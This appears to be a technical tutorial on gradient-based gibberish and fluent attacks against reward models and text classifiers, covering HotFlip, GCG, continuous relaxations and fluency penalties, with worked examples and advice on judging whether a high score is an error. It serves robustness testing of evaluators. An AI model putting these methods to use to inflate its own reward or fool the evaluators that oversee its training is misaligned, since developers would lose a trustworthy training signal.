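# Gibberish and fluent gradient-based attacks on reward models and text classifiers

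## Text evaluators and what counts as an error in one

A text evaluator is a model that maps text to a score or a label. Spam filters and sentiment classifiers are examples. Reward models are too, and they score how good a response to a prompt is. Developers use them to train chatbots because a training run produces far more responses than people could read. But anyone who can compute an evaluator's score can search for texts that raise it, and some of the texts they find do not deserve their scores.

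Such a search can take two forms. A gibberish attack searches for high-scoring text whether or not it is readable, and usually ends in a jumble of word fragments. A fluent attack also requires the text to be likely under a language model, or readable to people. Running both on the same evaluator can reveal a lot about where its errors lie, provided the tester can say what counts as an error, which depends on how the evaluator computes its score.

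### From text to a score

Language models, and the evaluators that developers build from them, work on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. English tokens correspond fairly closely to words, but in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. The model replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it inside the network. Tokens with related meanings tend to get nearby embeddings, so "sweet" is closer to "honey" than to "fried". Because the vocabulary is finite and the embedding space is continuous, most points in the space correspond to no token.

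A classifier's last step is simple enough to do by hand. In the 2025 draft of the same textbook, Jurafsky and Martin work through a small sentiment classifier for film reviews with six features, including the number of positive words, the number of negative words and the logarithm of the review's length. The classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant to get the logit, $z$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts the logit into a probability between 0 and 1. Their sample review has a logit of 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 for "positive" and 0.30 for "negative". The classifier labels the review positive because 0.70 exceeds the usual boundary of 0.5. Modern classifiers learn their features from data, but their last step is much the same.

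Reward models also end in a single number. Developers take a language model and attach a small layer that converts the network's final internal state into a score, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains. The training data consists of prompts with two responses each, one of which a human annotator or another language model has preferred. To connect scores with preferences, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a judge prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, given the prompt $x$, at

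$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $r$ is the score. The training loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice the judge really made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x,y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

If the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model assigns that choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the rejected response scores 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13, and training raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

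The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that a reward model only has to get the ranking right, so any order-preserving rescaling of the true reward would work. A score of +30 therefore means nothing by itself. Scores also cannot be compared across models. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models, and GPT-5's answers to the same 100 prompts averaged 17.48 on one and 8.12 on the other.

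The loss also constrains scores only on the kinds of pairs in the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the reward as a stand-in for whatever influenced the annotators' judgments of the responses they saw. If both responses in every pair are readable, no term in the loss compares a readable answer with gibberish. The network will still score gibberish, as it does any input, but training has done little to make that score sensible.

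*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the developer reads the score at the last token of the response and discards the outputs at all earlier tokens. Process reward models are an exception because they score each step of a chain of reasoning. Lambert describes a common version that learns from labels marking each step as correct or incorrect.

### The gradient of a score

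Every operation between the embeddings and the score is differentiable in practice, so a tester with access to the network's weights can compute how fast the score would change if any number in any embedding moved slightly. These rates of change together form the gradient of the score with respect to the embedding. For an embedding $e$ and a small move $\Delta$,

$$S(e + \Delta) \approx S(e) + \nabla S(e) \cdot \Delta.$$

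Suppose an embedding has two dimensions and the gradient of the score with respect to it is (0.5, −2). Moving the embedding by (0.1, −0.1) should then raise the score by about 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.25.

Researchers have long used this derivative to explain classifiers. The review *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) treats its size as a measure of how much a word matters to the output. An attacker also uses its direction, which shows how to change the input to raise the score.

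The formula holds for small moves, but swapping one token for another is a large one. A step along the gradient nearly always lands between tokens, so the tester has to pick a real token in that direction and score the actual text to check the prediction. The gradient can also mislead as an explanation. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) tested small sentiment networks on the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". In the simplest network, the gradient was concentrated on the second clause, yet the network correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative, so it must have been using the first clause in a way that the first derivative missed.

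### Perplexity, and three meanings of "on-distribution"

A fluent attack needs a measure of how likely a text is. A language model gives each possible next token a probability given the tokens before it, and multiplying these along a text gives the probability of the whole. Jurafsky and Martin contrast the sentence "all of a sudden I notice three guys standing on the sidewalk" with the same words in scrambled order, which get a far lower probability. Since the product shrinks as a text gets longer, researchers average the logarithms and convert back at the end. The result is the perplexity of a text of $l$ tokens:

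$$\text{ppl}(x) = \exp\left[-\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l} \log p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\right].$$

If a model assigns three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their negative logarithms are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079. These average 1.386, and the exponential of 1.386 is 4, which is the perplexity. Equivalently, the probabilities multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. On average, each token was about as hard to predict as a choice among four equally likely tokens. Text with lower perplexity is more predictable and usually, but not always, more fluent.

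Perplexity depends on the language model as well as on the text. *R&R* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2021), an attack that rewrites sentences to fool text classifiers, measures perplexity with a language model fine-tuned on the classifier's training texts. Low perplexity in its experiments therefore indicates that a sentence resembles those texts, which is a narrower property than being good English.

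The term "on-distribution" is ambiguous in the same way. A text is on-distribution if it falls within the range of texts that some source produces, so the term is of little use until one names the source. The source may be human writing in general, the evaluator's training data, or the outputs of a policy, which is a language model that developers train to produce text with a high score.

These ranges overlap, but a text can fall inside one and outside another. Jurafsky and Martin note that toxicity classifiers often flag harmless text in African American English. Such text is within the range of human writing, but the classifiers misjudge it, plausibly because their training data contained few examples of it or had them badly labelled. A policy's outputs also change during training.

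In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) rely on two of these senses of off-distribution. They attribute reward models' failures to responses outside the models' training data. But to find such responses, they measure how much two reward models disagree about each one, and keep it if the disagreement is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for samples from the initial policy. Some of the responses they found had no punctuation, which is odd for a chatbot but ordinary for a person typing on a phone. A string of random tokens, by contrast, is off-distribution in all three senses.

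### Standards for calling a score wrong

A high score on a strange text is an error only if the text is bad by some standard more reliable than the evaluator. Reward scores are meaningful only in comparison with each other, so a reward model makes an error when it ranks one response above another that is better by the more reliable standard. This is the basic criterion that Bukharin and colleagues use. A classifier makes an error when its label differs from the correct one. Testers can get the more reliable judgment from four main sources.

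Most evaluators are meant to imitate human judgment, and human raters come closest to it. They are slow and expensive, and their answers depend on how the question is worded. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) criticises studies that ask raters whether an original and an edited text are "similar". Two sentences that differ in a single word can look very similar but mean different things, so it is better to ask whether the edit preserves the meaning. Raters also need to be able to judge the task. Xu and colleagues skipped the label check on their fake-news data because it was too hard for crowd workers.

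A stronger "gold" model can judge thousands of attacks with little effort. In one set of experiments, Bukharin and colleagues relabeled a preference dataset with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, trained 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels, and used the large model to judge which attacks on the small ones had worked. The large model is right by definition in that setup, because it defined the preferences the small models were supposed to learn. Outside that setup, it can be wrong like any other reward model. The same researchers also attacked the large model, with a success rate above 80%, and used human judges and two large language models to evaluate those attacks. Gibberish calls for particular caution, because a gold model that, like the target, has never trained on it has no better basis for scoring it. If both models make the same mistake, their scores will agree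 and the tester will record no error.

Zhang and colleagues instead compare each attack's reward score with the score of a reference answer that GPT-5 wrote for the same prompt. This gives each prompt its own threshold, which avoids relying on the arbitrary zero point of reward scores. If gibberish scores above the reference, the reward model has made an error, because nobody would prefer a string of fragments to a competent answer. A readable response that scores above the reference may be the better answer, so someone has to read both to decide whether the score is an error.

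Most attacks on classifiers rely on the original label. The tester edits a text that people have already labelled and counts a changed prediction as an error, assuming that the edit did not change the true label. No one has to label the edited text, but the assumption needs checking.

### Where gibberish has no right label

Whether gibberish exposes an error depends on what the evaluator is supposed to decide. A reward model is supposed to give the higher score to the response that serves the prompt better. A sensible reply clearly does this better than a response made up entirely of fragments, so a reward model that scores the fragments higher is wrong.

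A sentiment classifier whose only labels are "positive" and "negative" must assign them probabilities that add up to 1, even for nonsense, where neither label is correct. The result can be arbitrary. Suppose the textbook classifier from earlier is given 66 tokens of nonsense, the same length as the sample review, containing none of the words or symbols it counts. Five of its six features are then zero. Length contributes 0.7 × 4.19 and the constant adds 0.1, so the logit is 3.03. The classifier labels the nonsense positive with a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.70 for the real review, which was rather warm. It is reasonable to object to that confidence, but the label is not an error, because the nonsense has no true label.

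Some classification tasks have a correct label even for nonsense. A toxicity detector that flags a meaningless string is wrong, because a text that insults no one is not toxic. If an attacker adds nonsense to a real review, the review's original label still applies as long as a reader can make out the review.

### When a readable edit changes the answer

Readable text has a correct label, but an edit may change it. The examples Xu and colleagues give of their attack vary widely in this respect. In one, a film review warns readers not to be fooled by "the impressive cast list" and calls the film pure junk. Replacing "the" with "this" flips the prediction from negative to positive, which is plainly an error. In another, a news item about a "private lab" that fired an analyst becomes an item about a "bio testing company", and the predicted topic changes from technology to business. An editor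 might well agree with the classifier. In a third, "What is die-casting?", which asks for a description, becomes "What is the technique of die-casting?", and the classifier now predicts that the answer should be an entity, which is at least arguable.

Crowd workers rated 100 edited sentences from each of three attack methods on whether they still belonged to their original class. Disagreement scored 0, uncertainty 0.5 and agreement 1. The average scores ranged from 0.99 for R&R, the study's own method, on news topics to 0.46 for TextFooler, an older word-substitution attack, on hate speech. Adjusting attack success rates for these scores can considerably change a comparison between methods. Against one hate-speech classifier, TextFooler changed the prediction in 30.6% of cases and R&R in 55.3%. If the rated sentences are typical, multiplying by the average scores of 0.46 and 0.76 shows that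 the prediction changed while the original label still applied in roughly 14% and 42% of cases.

Those corrected figures are probably somewhat too harsh, because people also disagree with the labels of unedited sentences, and tweets labelled as hate speech are a noisy source. The raters saw only edited sentences, but other studies included the originals as a control. For *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), two judges classified a shuffled mix of originals and edits without being told which was which. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) also had people classify the originals, and counted only a drop in accuracy from originals to edits as evidence that the edits changed the label. That seems the right way to use the original label as a standard.

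### Random text and equal effort

When a gibberish search finds a string that a reward model scores above a good answer, the search may have found something specific, or the model may give high scores to nonsense in general. Scoring uniformly random tokens shows which is the case. Zhang and colleagues drew random sequences of 2,048 tokens and got a mean score of −3.42 from a reward model built on Llama, where no sequence beat its reference answer. On a second reward model, built on Qwen, the mean was −7.94 and 1% of the sequences did. High-scoring gibberish on these models therefore has to come from the search. The toy sentiment classifier, by contrast, gives a high score to nearly any long nonsense, so a high score there is not evidence that a sophisticated attack works.

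Reward models score some kinds of nonsense much lower than others. Before any optimisation, Zhang and colleagues scored random token sequences and ordinary chatbot responses in which they had replaced every token according to a fixed random substitution. On the Llama-based model, the altered responses averaged −18.15, almost 15 points below the random sequences. Searches that begin from different kinds of nonsense may therefore start at very different scores.

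The quantity of interest is the gap in score between the best gibberish text and the best fluent text that a tester finds on the same evaluator with the same effort. The unrestricted search covers fluent texts too, so the true gap can't be negative. A negative measured gap means that the unrestricted search got stuck or stopped too early. More generally, any difference in how the tester ran the two searches becomes part of the measured gap.

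The starting text affects fluency as well as score. On the hate-speech data, TextFooler's sentences had lower perplexity than R&R's, which Xu and colleagues traced to the originals. The originals on which TextFooler succeeded had an average log perplexity of 3.24. R&R also succeeded on harder ones, so the average for its originals was 3.94. A tester who gives both searches the same originals should therefore also compare results on the originals where both succeeded, or count the failures.

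Length can matter even more. When Zhang and colleagues scored truncated versions of one set of their gibberish responses, the mean score stayed modest up to 1,792 tokens, where it was about +7, but jumped above +30 at the full 2,048 tokens. A tester who compared 1,792 tokens of gibberish with 2,048 tokens of fluent text would have missed almost all of the effect.

The number of evaluator calls needs to be held fixed when comparing attack methods, because a search keeps its best result, and the best of many tries beats the best of a few even when the method is no better. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 4 draws lies on average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean, and the best of 50 about 2.2. Bukharin and colleagues generated 4 attacks per prompt with their own method and 50 with each of two older ones. These numbers don't measure the effort involved, because their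 method first trains a policy against the reward model, which takes a great many more calls. The smaller number of attacks therefore doesn't show that their method succeeded at a disadvantage. A fair count includes every text the evaluator scores and every gradient computation, from the start of the search to its end. A fluent search also uses computation on the language model that checks its text, which the tester has to report separately because the count of evaluator calls leaves it out.

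## Searching for high-scoring text without a fluency constraint

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, a 20-token answer has about 2.56 million neighbours that differ from it in exactly one token. A tester could find the best one by running the evaluator on all of them, but that would complete only one step of the search. Practical methods use the gradient to avoid most of those runs, and they differ mainly in how much they rely on it.

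### Estimating the value of a swap

The standard estimate comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, who attacked a news classifier that read text character by character. Suppose the token $x$ at some position has embedding $e_x$, and the gradient of the score with respect to that embedding is $g$. Replacing $x$ with another token $v$ moves the embedding by $e_v - e_x$, so the linear approximation from the previous section predicts a gain of

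$$\Delta S \approx (e_v - e_x)\cdot g.$$

One forward pass (running the network to get the score) and one backward pass (computing the gradient) give $g$ for every position at once. Each candidate then requires only a dot product. For a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 100, this replaces about 20,000 forward passes.

Papers often write the estimate in terms of one-hot vectors. A token's one-hot vector has a 1 at the token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying it by the embedding table gives that token's embedding. By the chain rule, the derivative of the score with respect to entry $v$ of the vector is $e_v \cdot g$. The estimate's other term, $e_x \cdot g$, is the same for every candidate at a position, so it doesn't change their ranking, but it matters when comparing swaps at different positions.

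Ebrahimi and colleagues combined the estimate with a beam search, which keeps several partly edited texts, extends each with promising changes and recomputes the gradient along the way. In one example, changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto changed the classifier's label from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. With a beam of 10 and up to a tenth of the characters altered, the attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of texts, even when the wrong label had to reach a confidence of 0.9. A greedy search, which follows a single text, did less well. The classifier was a small recurrent network of a kind that developers now rarely use, and the limit on edits kept most of the texts readable. The estimate also works for tokens and for any differentiable score.

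### Rescoring the candidates

HotFlip relies on the estimate to choose the swap. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, developed for attacking chatbots, uses it only to draw up a shortlist. Applied to an evaluator's score, each step of GCG goes as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at every position that the search may change.
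2. At each of these positions, list the $k$ tokens with the highest predicted gains.
3. Draw a random batch of $B$ swaps from the lists, each changing one position.
4. Run the evaluator on the $B$ resulting texts and continue from the one with the highest score.

An invented example shows the difference from HotFlip. The current token is "fine", with embedding (1, 0), and the gradient at its position is (0.5, 2.0). There are four candidates to replace it:

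| Candidate | Embedding | Distance from "fine" | Predicted gain | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | (1.6, 0.4) | 0.72 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| "thanks" | (1.2, 0.9) | 0.92 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| "]]>" | (0.4, 2.0) | 2.09 | 3.7 | 2.6 |
| "zx" | (0, 2.5) | 2.69 | 4.5 | 0.3 |

For "zx", the embedding moves by (−1, 2.5), so the predicted gain is −0.5 + 5.0 = 4.5. HotFlip uses only this estimate, so it picks "zx", and the score rises by only 0.3. GCG runs the evaluator on all four candidates and picks "]]>", which raises the score by 2.6. The estimate is off by 0.2 for "good" but by 4.2 for "zx", because a derivative describes the score only close to the current embedding and "zx" is the token furthest from "fine". Neither method picks "good" or "thanks", the words a person might have written.

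An earlier method, AutoPrompt, also rescored its candidates, but it chose one position and tried replacements only there. GCG spreads the batch of candidates over all positions, and Zou and colleagues found that this worked far better for the same number of forward passes. When the goal was to make a language model output one exact string, GCG succeeded in 88% of cases and AutoPrompt in 25%.

The shortlist can come from a fairly rough estimate because the evaluator's actual score decides each swap. The ARCA algorithm, from *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (2023), works on one position at a time. It averages linear estimates taken at several random tokens, since an estimate taken at a single token is less accurate for tokens farther away, and then computes the exact objective for the top candidates. A more recent variant, in *Fast Adversarial Attacks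 with Gradient Prediction* (2026), skips the backward pass and uses a linear map to predict the gradient from the network's internal state during the forward pass.

Most of the computation goes into rescoring candidates. GCG's original setting used 500 steps with 512 candidates each, and *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the total at about 256,000 forward passes for a single string. Shorter strings allow smaller searches. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) applies GCG to language-model judges that answer yes or no. It optimised three tokens for at most 50 steps with 128 candidates per step, or up to 6,400 forward passes per attempt, and restarted from random punctuation until it had 70 successful strings.

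### Adapting the search to an evaluator

GCG originally minimised a loss that falls as a chosen reply becomes more probable. This loss suits a yes-or-no judge, where the chosen reply is "YES", but not a reward model, which returns a number instead of a reply. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) therefore used a squared-error loss on the reward value in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, and searched for both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring responses.

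A squared-error loss needs a target score. If the target is 50, a response that scores 4 has a loss of 2,116 and one that scores 6 has a loss of 1,936. As long as the target is higher than any score the search can reach, a higher score always means a lower loss, so the search ranks texts as if it were maximising the score. If the search can reach the target, it will stop raising the score there, and the tester will underestimate how high the score can go.

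GCG can also cycle between the same texts when the string is short. It moves to the best text in each batch even if that text scores lower than the current one. This lets it cross a shallow dip in the score, but it can also return to a text it has just left. Suppose text X scores 5 and its best neighbour, Y, scores 4. The search moves from X to Y, finds that X is the best neighbour of Y, and moves back. With $k = 256$ and $B = 512$, a 20-token string has 5,120 listed swaps and a random batch covers about a tenth of them, so the batch will often omit the swap back to X. A 2-token string has only 512 listed swaps and a batch covers about 63% of them, so the search is more likely to return to X.

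Li and colleagues fix this by recording every string the search has scored and skipping any that come up again. Christian and colleagues adopted this and Faster-GCG's other changes, and found them especially important for strings of two to five tokens.

Another of those changes addresses the "zx" problem by penalising candidates for their distance from the current token. In the example, subtracting 1.5 times the distance from each predicted gain leaves "]]>" with 0.57, "thanks" with 0.52, "zx" with 0.46 and "good" with 0.02, so the right token can now be picked from the estimates alone. With a multiplier of 2, "thanks" ranks first, so too heavy a penalty makes the search miss the largest gain. Faster-GCG also takes candidates in order of their adjusted estimates, whereas the original GCG draws them at random.

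GCG swaps tokens without adding or removing any, so the tester has to vary the string's length across runs. The tester also has to choose a starting string. Christian and colleagues began some runs with a row of "x"s, some with a few sentences explaining that no thing is objectively the best, and others with a list of words that had scored well on their own. The final string can split into different tokens when its text is tokenized again, so the tester should rescore that text before recording a result.

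Where the tokens go affects both the search and how its results are judged. Christian and colleagues used them as the whole answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) instead added them to flawed solutions to competition mathematics problems and measured whether process reward models then scored the solutions higher. Some of the models, from Skywork, estimate the chance of success at each step, and the last step's score becomes the solution's score, so the researchers put the tokens at the end. A Qwen model identifies the first wrong step, and the lowest step score becomes the solution's score. Tokens placed after the mistake cannot change the wrong step's score, so for this model the researchers put them between the problem and the solution. When tokens are added to a flawed solution, the tester knows the correct verdict in advance, but the search has less freedom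 than when it writes the whole answer.

### Searching over mixtures of tokens

A tester can also avoid swaps altogether. In a continuous relaxation, each position holds a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, and the network receives the weighted average of the embeddings,

$$\hat e_i = \sum_{v} p_{i,v}\, e_v.$$

The score is now a smooth function of the probabilities, so the tester can use ordinary gradient ascent and change every position at once. But the resulting probabilities are hard to convert back to real tokens. An equal mixture of "thanks" and "]]>" from the example has the embedding (0.8, 1.45), which matches neither token. If the search ends there, the high score is for an input that can't be written as text.

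Gumbel-softmax is a common way of keeping the mixtures closer to real tokens. The search stores a number $z_v$ for each token, adds random noise $G_v$ from a Gumbel distribution, and computes

$$p_v = \frac{\exp\big((z_v + G_v)/T\big)}{\sum_{u} \exp\big((z_u + G_u)/T\big)}.$$

When the temperature $T$ is low, each sample puts nearly all its probability on one token, so the network sees something close to real text. But the token can change from sample to sample, because nothing so far forces the stored numbers to favour one of them. An entropy penalty does that. Tiwari and colleagues maximise the average score minus $\lambda\Omega$, where

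$$\Omega = -\sum_{i}\sum_{v} p_{i,v}\log p_{i,v}.$$

A position with all its weight on one token adds nothing to $\Omega$. A position split evenly between two tokens adds 0.69, and one spread evenly over 150,000 tokens adds 11.9.

Tiwari and colleagues raised the weight $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 over 1,000 iterations, with the temperature fixed at 1, where samples can still mix tokens. For 100 positions, each with its probability spread evenly over 150,000 tokens, the penalty would be about 0.12 at the initial weight and 119 at the final one. The score in the Skywork models is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the penalty leaves the search free to mix tokens at first but eventually forces it toward a single token at each position. Those tokens may score worse than the mixture did, which is another reason to rescore the final text.

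The evidence on which route works better is mixed. GBDA, a Gumbel-softmax method from 2021, never succeeded in Zou and colleagues' test with exact target strings. But *GPT, But Backwards* (Skapars, Manino and colleagues, 2025) found that SODA, a newer relaxation it introduced, did much better than GCG on a related problem. Each method tried to recover a hidden input from the scores a small language model had assigned to every possible next token after that input. For random inputs of one to ten tokens and similar computation time, SODA recovered 79.5% and GCG recovered 11.8%.

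SODA uses a plain softmax without the noise. It also shrinks the stored numbers towards zero at every step, periodically clears the optimiser's memory and sometimes starts again from random values. Its success rate fell to 44.2% without the resets and to 20.0% without the shrinking. When the methods had only 25 tokens of output text to work from, SODA recovered 3.6% of the inputs and GCG 1.7%. SODA's success rate is a good reason to try both routes, but it doesn't show how well SODA would work on reward models, because an evaluator's score is a different objective, a single number with no known best value.

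### Why the result is usually gibberish

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) describes GCG's typical output as incoherent sequences that mix languages, scripts, punctuation and fragments of words. The paper searches for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. This resembles attacking an evaluator because both searches raise one number computed from a text. The paper attributes the gibberish to the lack of any constraint on the token sequence, and the same explanation applies to a search on an evaluator's score. In the example, the search prefers "]]>" to "thanks" because it gains 2.6 rather than 1.2, even though it ruins the sentence.

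Unlikely strings also vastly outnumber likely ones. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are about $10^{102}$ strings of 20 tokens. If fluent text has a perplexity of 20, roughly $20^{20}$, or $10^{26}$, of these strings are likely, which is about one in $10^{76}$.

The larger pool tends to have the higher maximum score. If scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest of $10^{26}$ would be about 11 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of $10^{102}$ about 22. Real scores are not independent, and gibberish has a lower average score, as Zhang and colleagues found when they scored random tokens. But the search selects the highest score, which can still come from an enormous group with a low average.

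Changing one token at a time makes it harder to keep text fluent. Turning one good sentence into another usually takes several coordinated changes, and the versions in between are often ungrammatical. GCG selects swaps only by the score of the resulting text. Once a few swaps have broken the grammar, later ones can do little further damage to it, and repairing it does nothing for the search.

When Ebrahimi and colleagues moved from changing characters to changing words, they restricted the swaps to preserve meaning. Readers can usually understand a sentence with a changed letter, but a changed word can reverse its meaning. The two words therefore had to have similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and the attack left function words such as "the" unchanged. Under these rules, it produced only 41 successful examples with one or two swaps, or 2% of the test sentences that the sentiment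 classifier had labelled correctly.

Gibberish can still be informative. Cardoso and colleagues had three raters judge whether the optimised strings revealed what each of 60 features responded to. The more strongly GCG's strings activated a feature, the easier the pattern was to recognise (a correlation of 0.65), and most of the strings that activated a feature more than the strongest natural-text example did were interpretable. Gibberish is therefore worth checking for recurring words. It is less useful for predicting what a policy would learn to write. *AdvJudge-Zero* treats GCG as the stronger worst-case attack but notes that its tokens may be far from anything a language model would naturally produce.

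### How the search fails

Even within the shortlist, the linear estimate is a weak predictor of which swaps will help. Cardoso and colleagues returned to stored search paths for 50 features, drew new swaps from the 1,024 that the gradient ranked highest, and recorded which ones helped. The helpful swaps were spread almost evenly across the ranks, but the top ranks accounted for a disproportionate share of the total improvement. The gradient therefore seems to help mainly by occasionally identifying an excellent candidate.

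When Cardoso and colleagues let a language model propose swaps instead, some that helped were ones the gradient estimate had ranked near the bottom. These were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens. This casts some doubt on taking candidates strictly in ranked order, as Faster-GCG does. However, Faster-GCG adds a distance penalty that changes the order, and Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate without it.

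The search can also end at a local optimum, a text that no available swap improves even though better texts exist several swaps away. The result depends partly on luck and on the starting prompt. In another experiment, Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from each of two starting prompts on 50 features, most of them hard. The median gap between the best and worst runs from the same prompt was 20% of the feature's strongest activation in natural text. Starting from a prompt written by a language model led to a better result than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

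ADAPT begins with a beam search, then mixes gradient-based swaps with swaps proposed by a language model. In its developers' own comparison, it found a stronger activation than GCG for 70.4% of 486 features, so GCG had often stopped well short of the strongest activation possible. GCG used only 32 candidates per step for each of six prompts, compared with the original 512, and a longer run would probably have narrowed the difference. Testers should still start the search from several kinds of text and report the spread of results along with the best one.

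### When a search finds nothing

When a search fails to raise the score, the evaluator may be robust, or the search may have missed the strings that would fool it. One way to tell which is to test the search on problems known to have a solution. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) did this with GPT-2, an early language model. They used brute force to find strings that made the model output a token it would otherwise produce about once in a million times, then tested whether ARCA and GBDA could find such a string. ARCA solved 11.1% of the cases and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, they solved 30.6% and 9.5%. Every case had a solution, so the failures were due to the search methods. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better attacks would succeed on models that seemed robust, and GCG did so a month later.

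GCG itself has since missed 88% of the hidden inputs in such a test by Skapars and colleagues. They call a failed search ambiguous, because the input may not exist, may have a different length or may have escaped the search. They also use past success rates to interpret failures. SODA finds 90% of random 4-token inputs within 1,000 iterations, so if it finds nothing, they conclude with 90% confidence that any matching input has some other length. The success rate alone doesn't justify that conclusion, because it is the chance of finding a 4-token input if one exists, and the right confidence also depends on how likely such an input was before the search. Knowing the success rate still makes a failure much easier to interpret.

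Testers can run a similar check on reward models. Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabularies of ten reward models as a one-word answer, about 128,000 tokens for the models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. A tester who has these scores knows the best one-token answer and can see whether GCG finds it from different starting points. A search that fails this test deserves little trust at 50 tokens, but passing it doesn't show that the search works on longer answers. A Llama 3 model already has 16 billion possible two-token answers, too many to score, so the best score a search finds for longer strings is only a lower bound on the highest score the evaluator can give.

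Tiwari and colleagues' results show that a failed search can be mistaken for robustness. Their token search could not raise the Qwen model's scores on the flawed solutions it was attacking, and they concluded that the model resists this kind of optimisation, probably because the lowest step score determines the overall score. But when they trained a policy against the same model, its reward reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 training steps. The two attacks are not directly comparable, because the policy could write any text while the token search had to leave the flawed solution in place. It may be that no inserted string works, or this search, run with a single random seed, may have missed one that does. They also tried inserting a single token, and in that case scoring every token in the vocabulary would have shown whether any insertion worked.

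## Adding a fluency constraint to the search

In the previous section's example, the search chose "]]>" over "thanks" because it compared the candidates only by their scores. A fluent attack also uses a language model. The tester can subtract a penalty for unlikely text from the score, reject text that is too unlikely, or have the language model propose the candidates or write the whole text. These options differ in the amount of computation they need, and they can select different texts from the same candidates.

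### Penalties and caps

With a penalty, the search looks for the text $x$ that maximises

$$S(x) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1}),$$

where $S$ is the evaluator's score, $n$ is the number of tokens and $p$ comes from the language model. The second term is $-\lambda$ times the logarithm of the perplexity, so a larger weight $\lambda$ makes the search give up more score for likelier text. With a hard cap, the search maximises $S(x)$ alone but considers only texts whose perplexity is below a limit.

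Suppose a language model assigns the log-probabilities below to the candidates from the earlier example. To keep the arithmetic short, we apply the penalty only to the swapped token, not to the tokens after it.

| Token | True gain | Log-probability | Total at λ = 0.1 | Total at λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" (no change) | 0 | −2.0 | −0.20 | −0.40 |
| "good" | 0.9 | −1.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
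| "thanks" | 1.2 | −6.0 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| "]]>" | 2.6 | −12.0 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| "zx" | 0.3 | −14.0 | −1.10 | −2.50 |

The winner changes from "]]>" to "good" at λ ≈ 0.16, where 2.6 − 12λ equals 0.9 − 1.5λ. No weight λ makes "thanks" win, because it beats "good" only when λ is below 0.07 and beats "]]>" only when λ is above 0.23. A cap at −7 does select "thanks", because it rules out "]]>" and "zx", leaving "thanks" with the highest score.

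A graph of gain against log-probability shows why. At a log-probability of −6, "thanks" has a gain of 1.2, which is below the 1.63 on the straight line from "good" to "]]>". A weighted sum can find only the candidates that a rubber band stretched around all the points would touch. A cap can find any candidate that no other candidate beats on both gain and log-probability.

Because a fluency penalty has a gradient, the shortlist of swaps can take fluency into account instead of filling up with tokens that a later check would reject. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) points out that the evaluator and the language model must then use the same tokenizer. A reward model usually shares a tokenizer with the language model it was built from. For other evaluators, the tester may have to train a language model with a matching tokenizer.

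The weight is also hard to choose. Reward scores have no fixed scale, so a weight that suits one reward model can't be relied on to suit another. Too heavy a penalty also makes the search less effective. Cardoso and colleagues, who searched for text that activates features inside a language model, reran GCG with penalty weights of 0.3, 1, 3 and 9 to test whether a fluency term might help the search avoid local optima, but heavier weights led to weaker activations. At a weight of 1, their raters found the resulting text no easier to interpret than plain GCG's. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) found a similar trade-off when optimising prompts to reproduce the effect of a given original. More readable prompts reproduced that effect less well.

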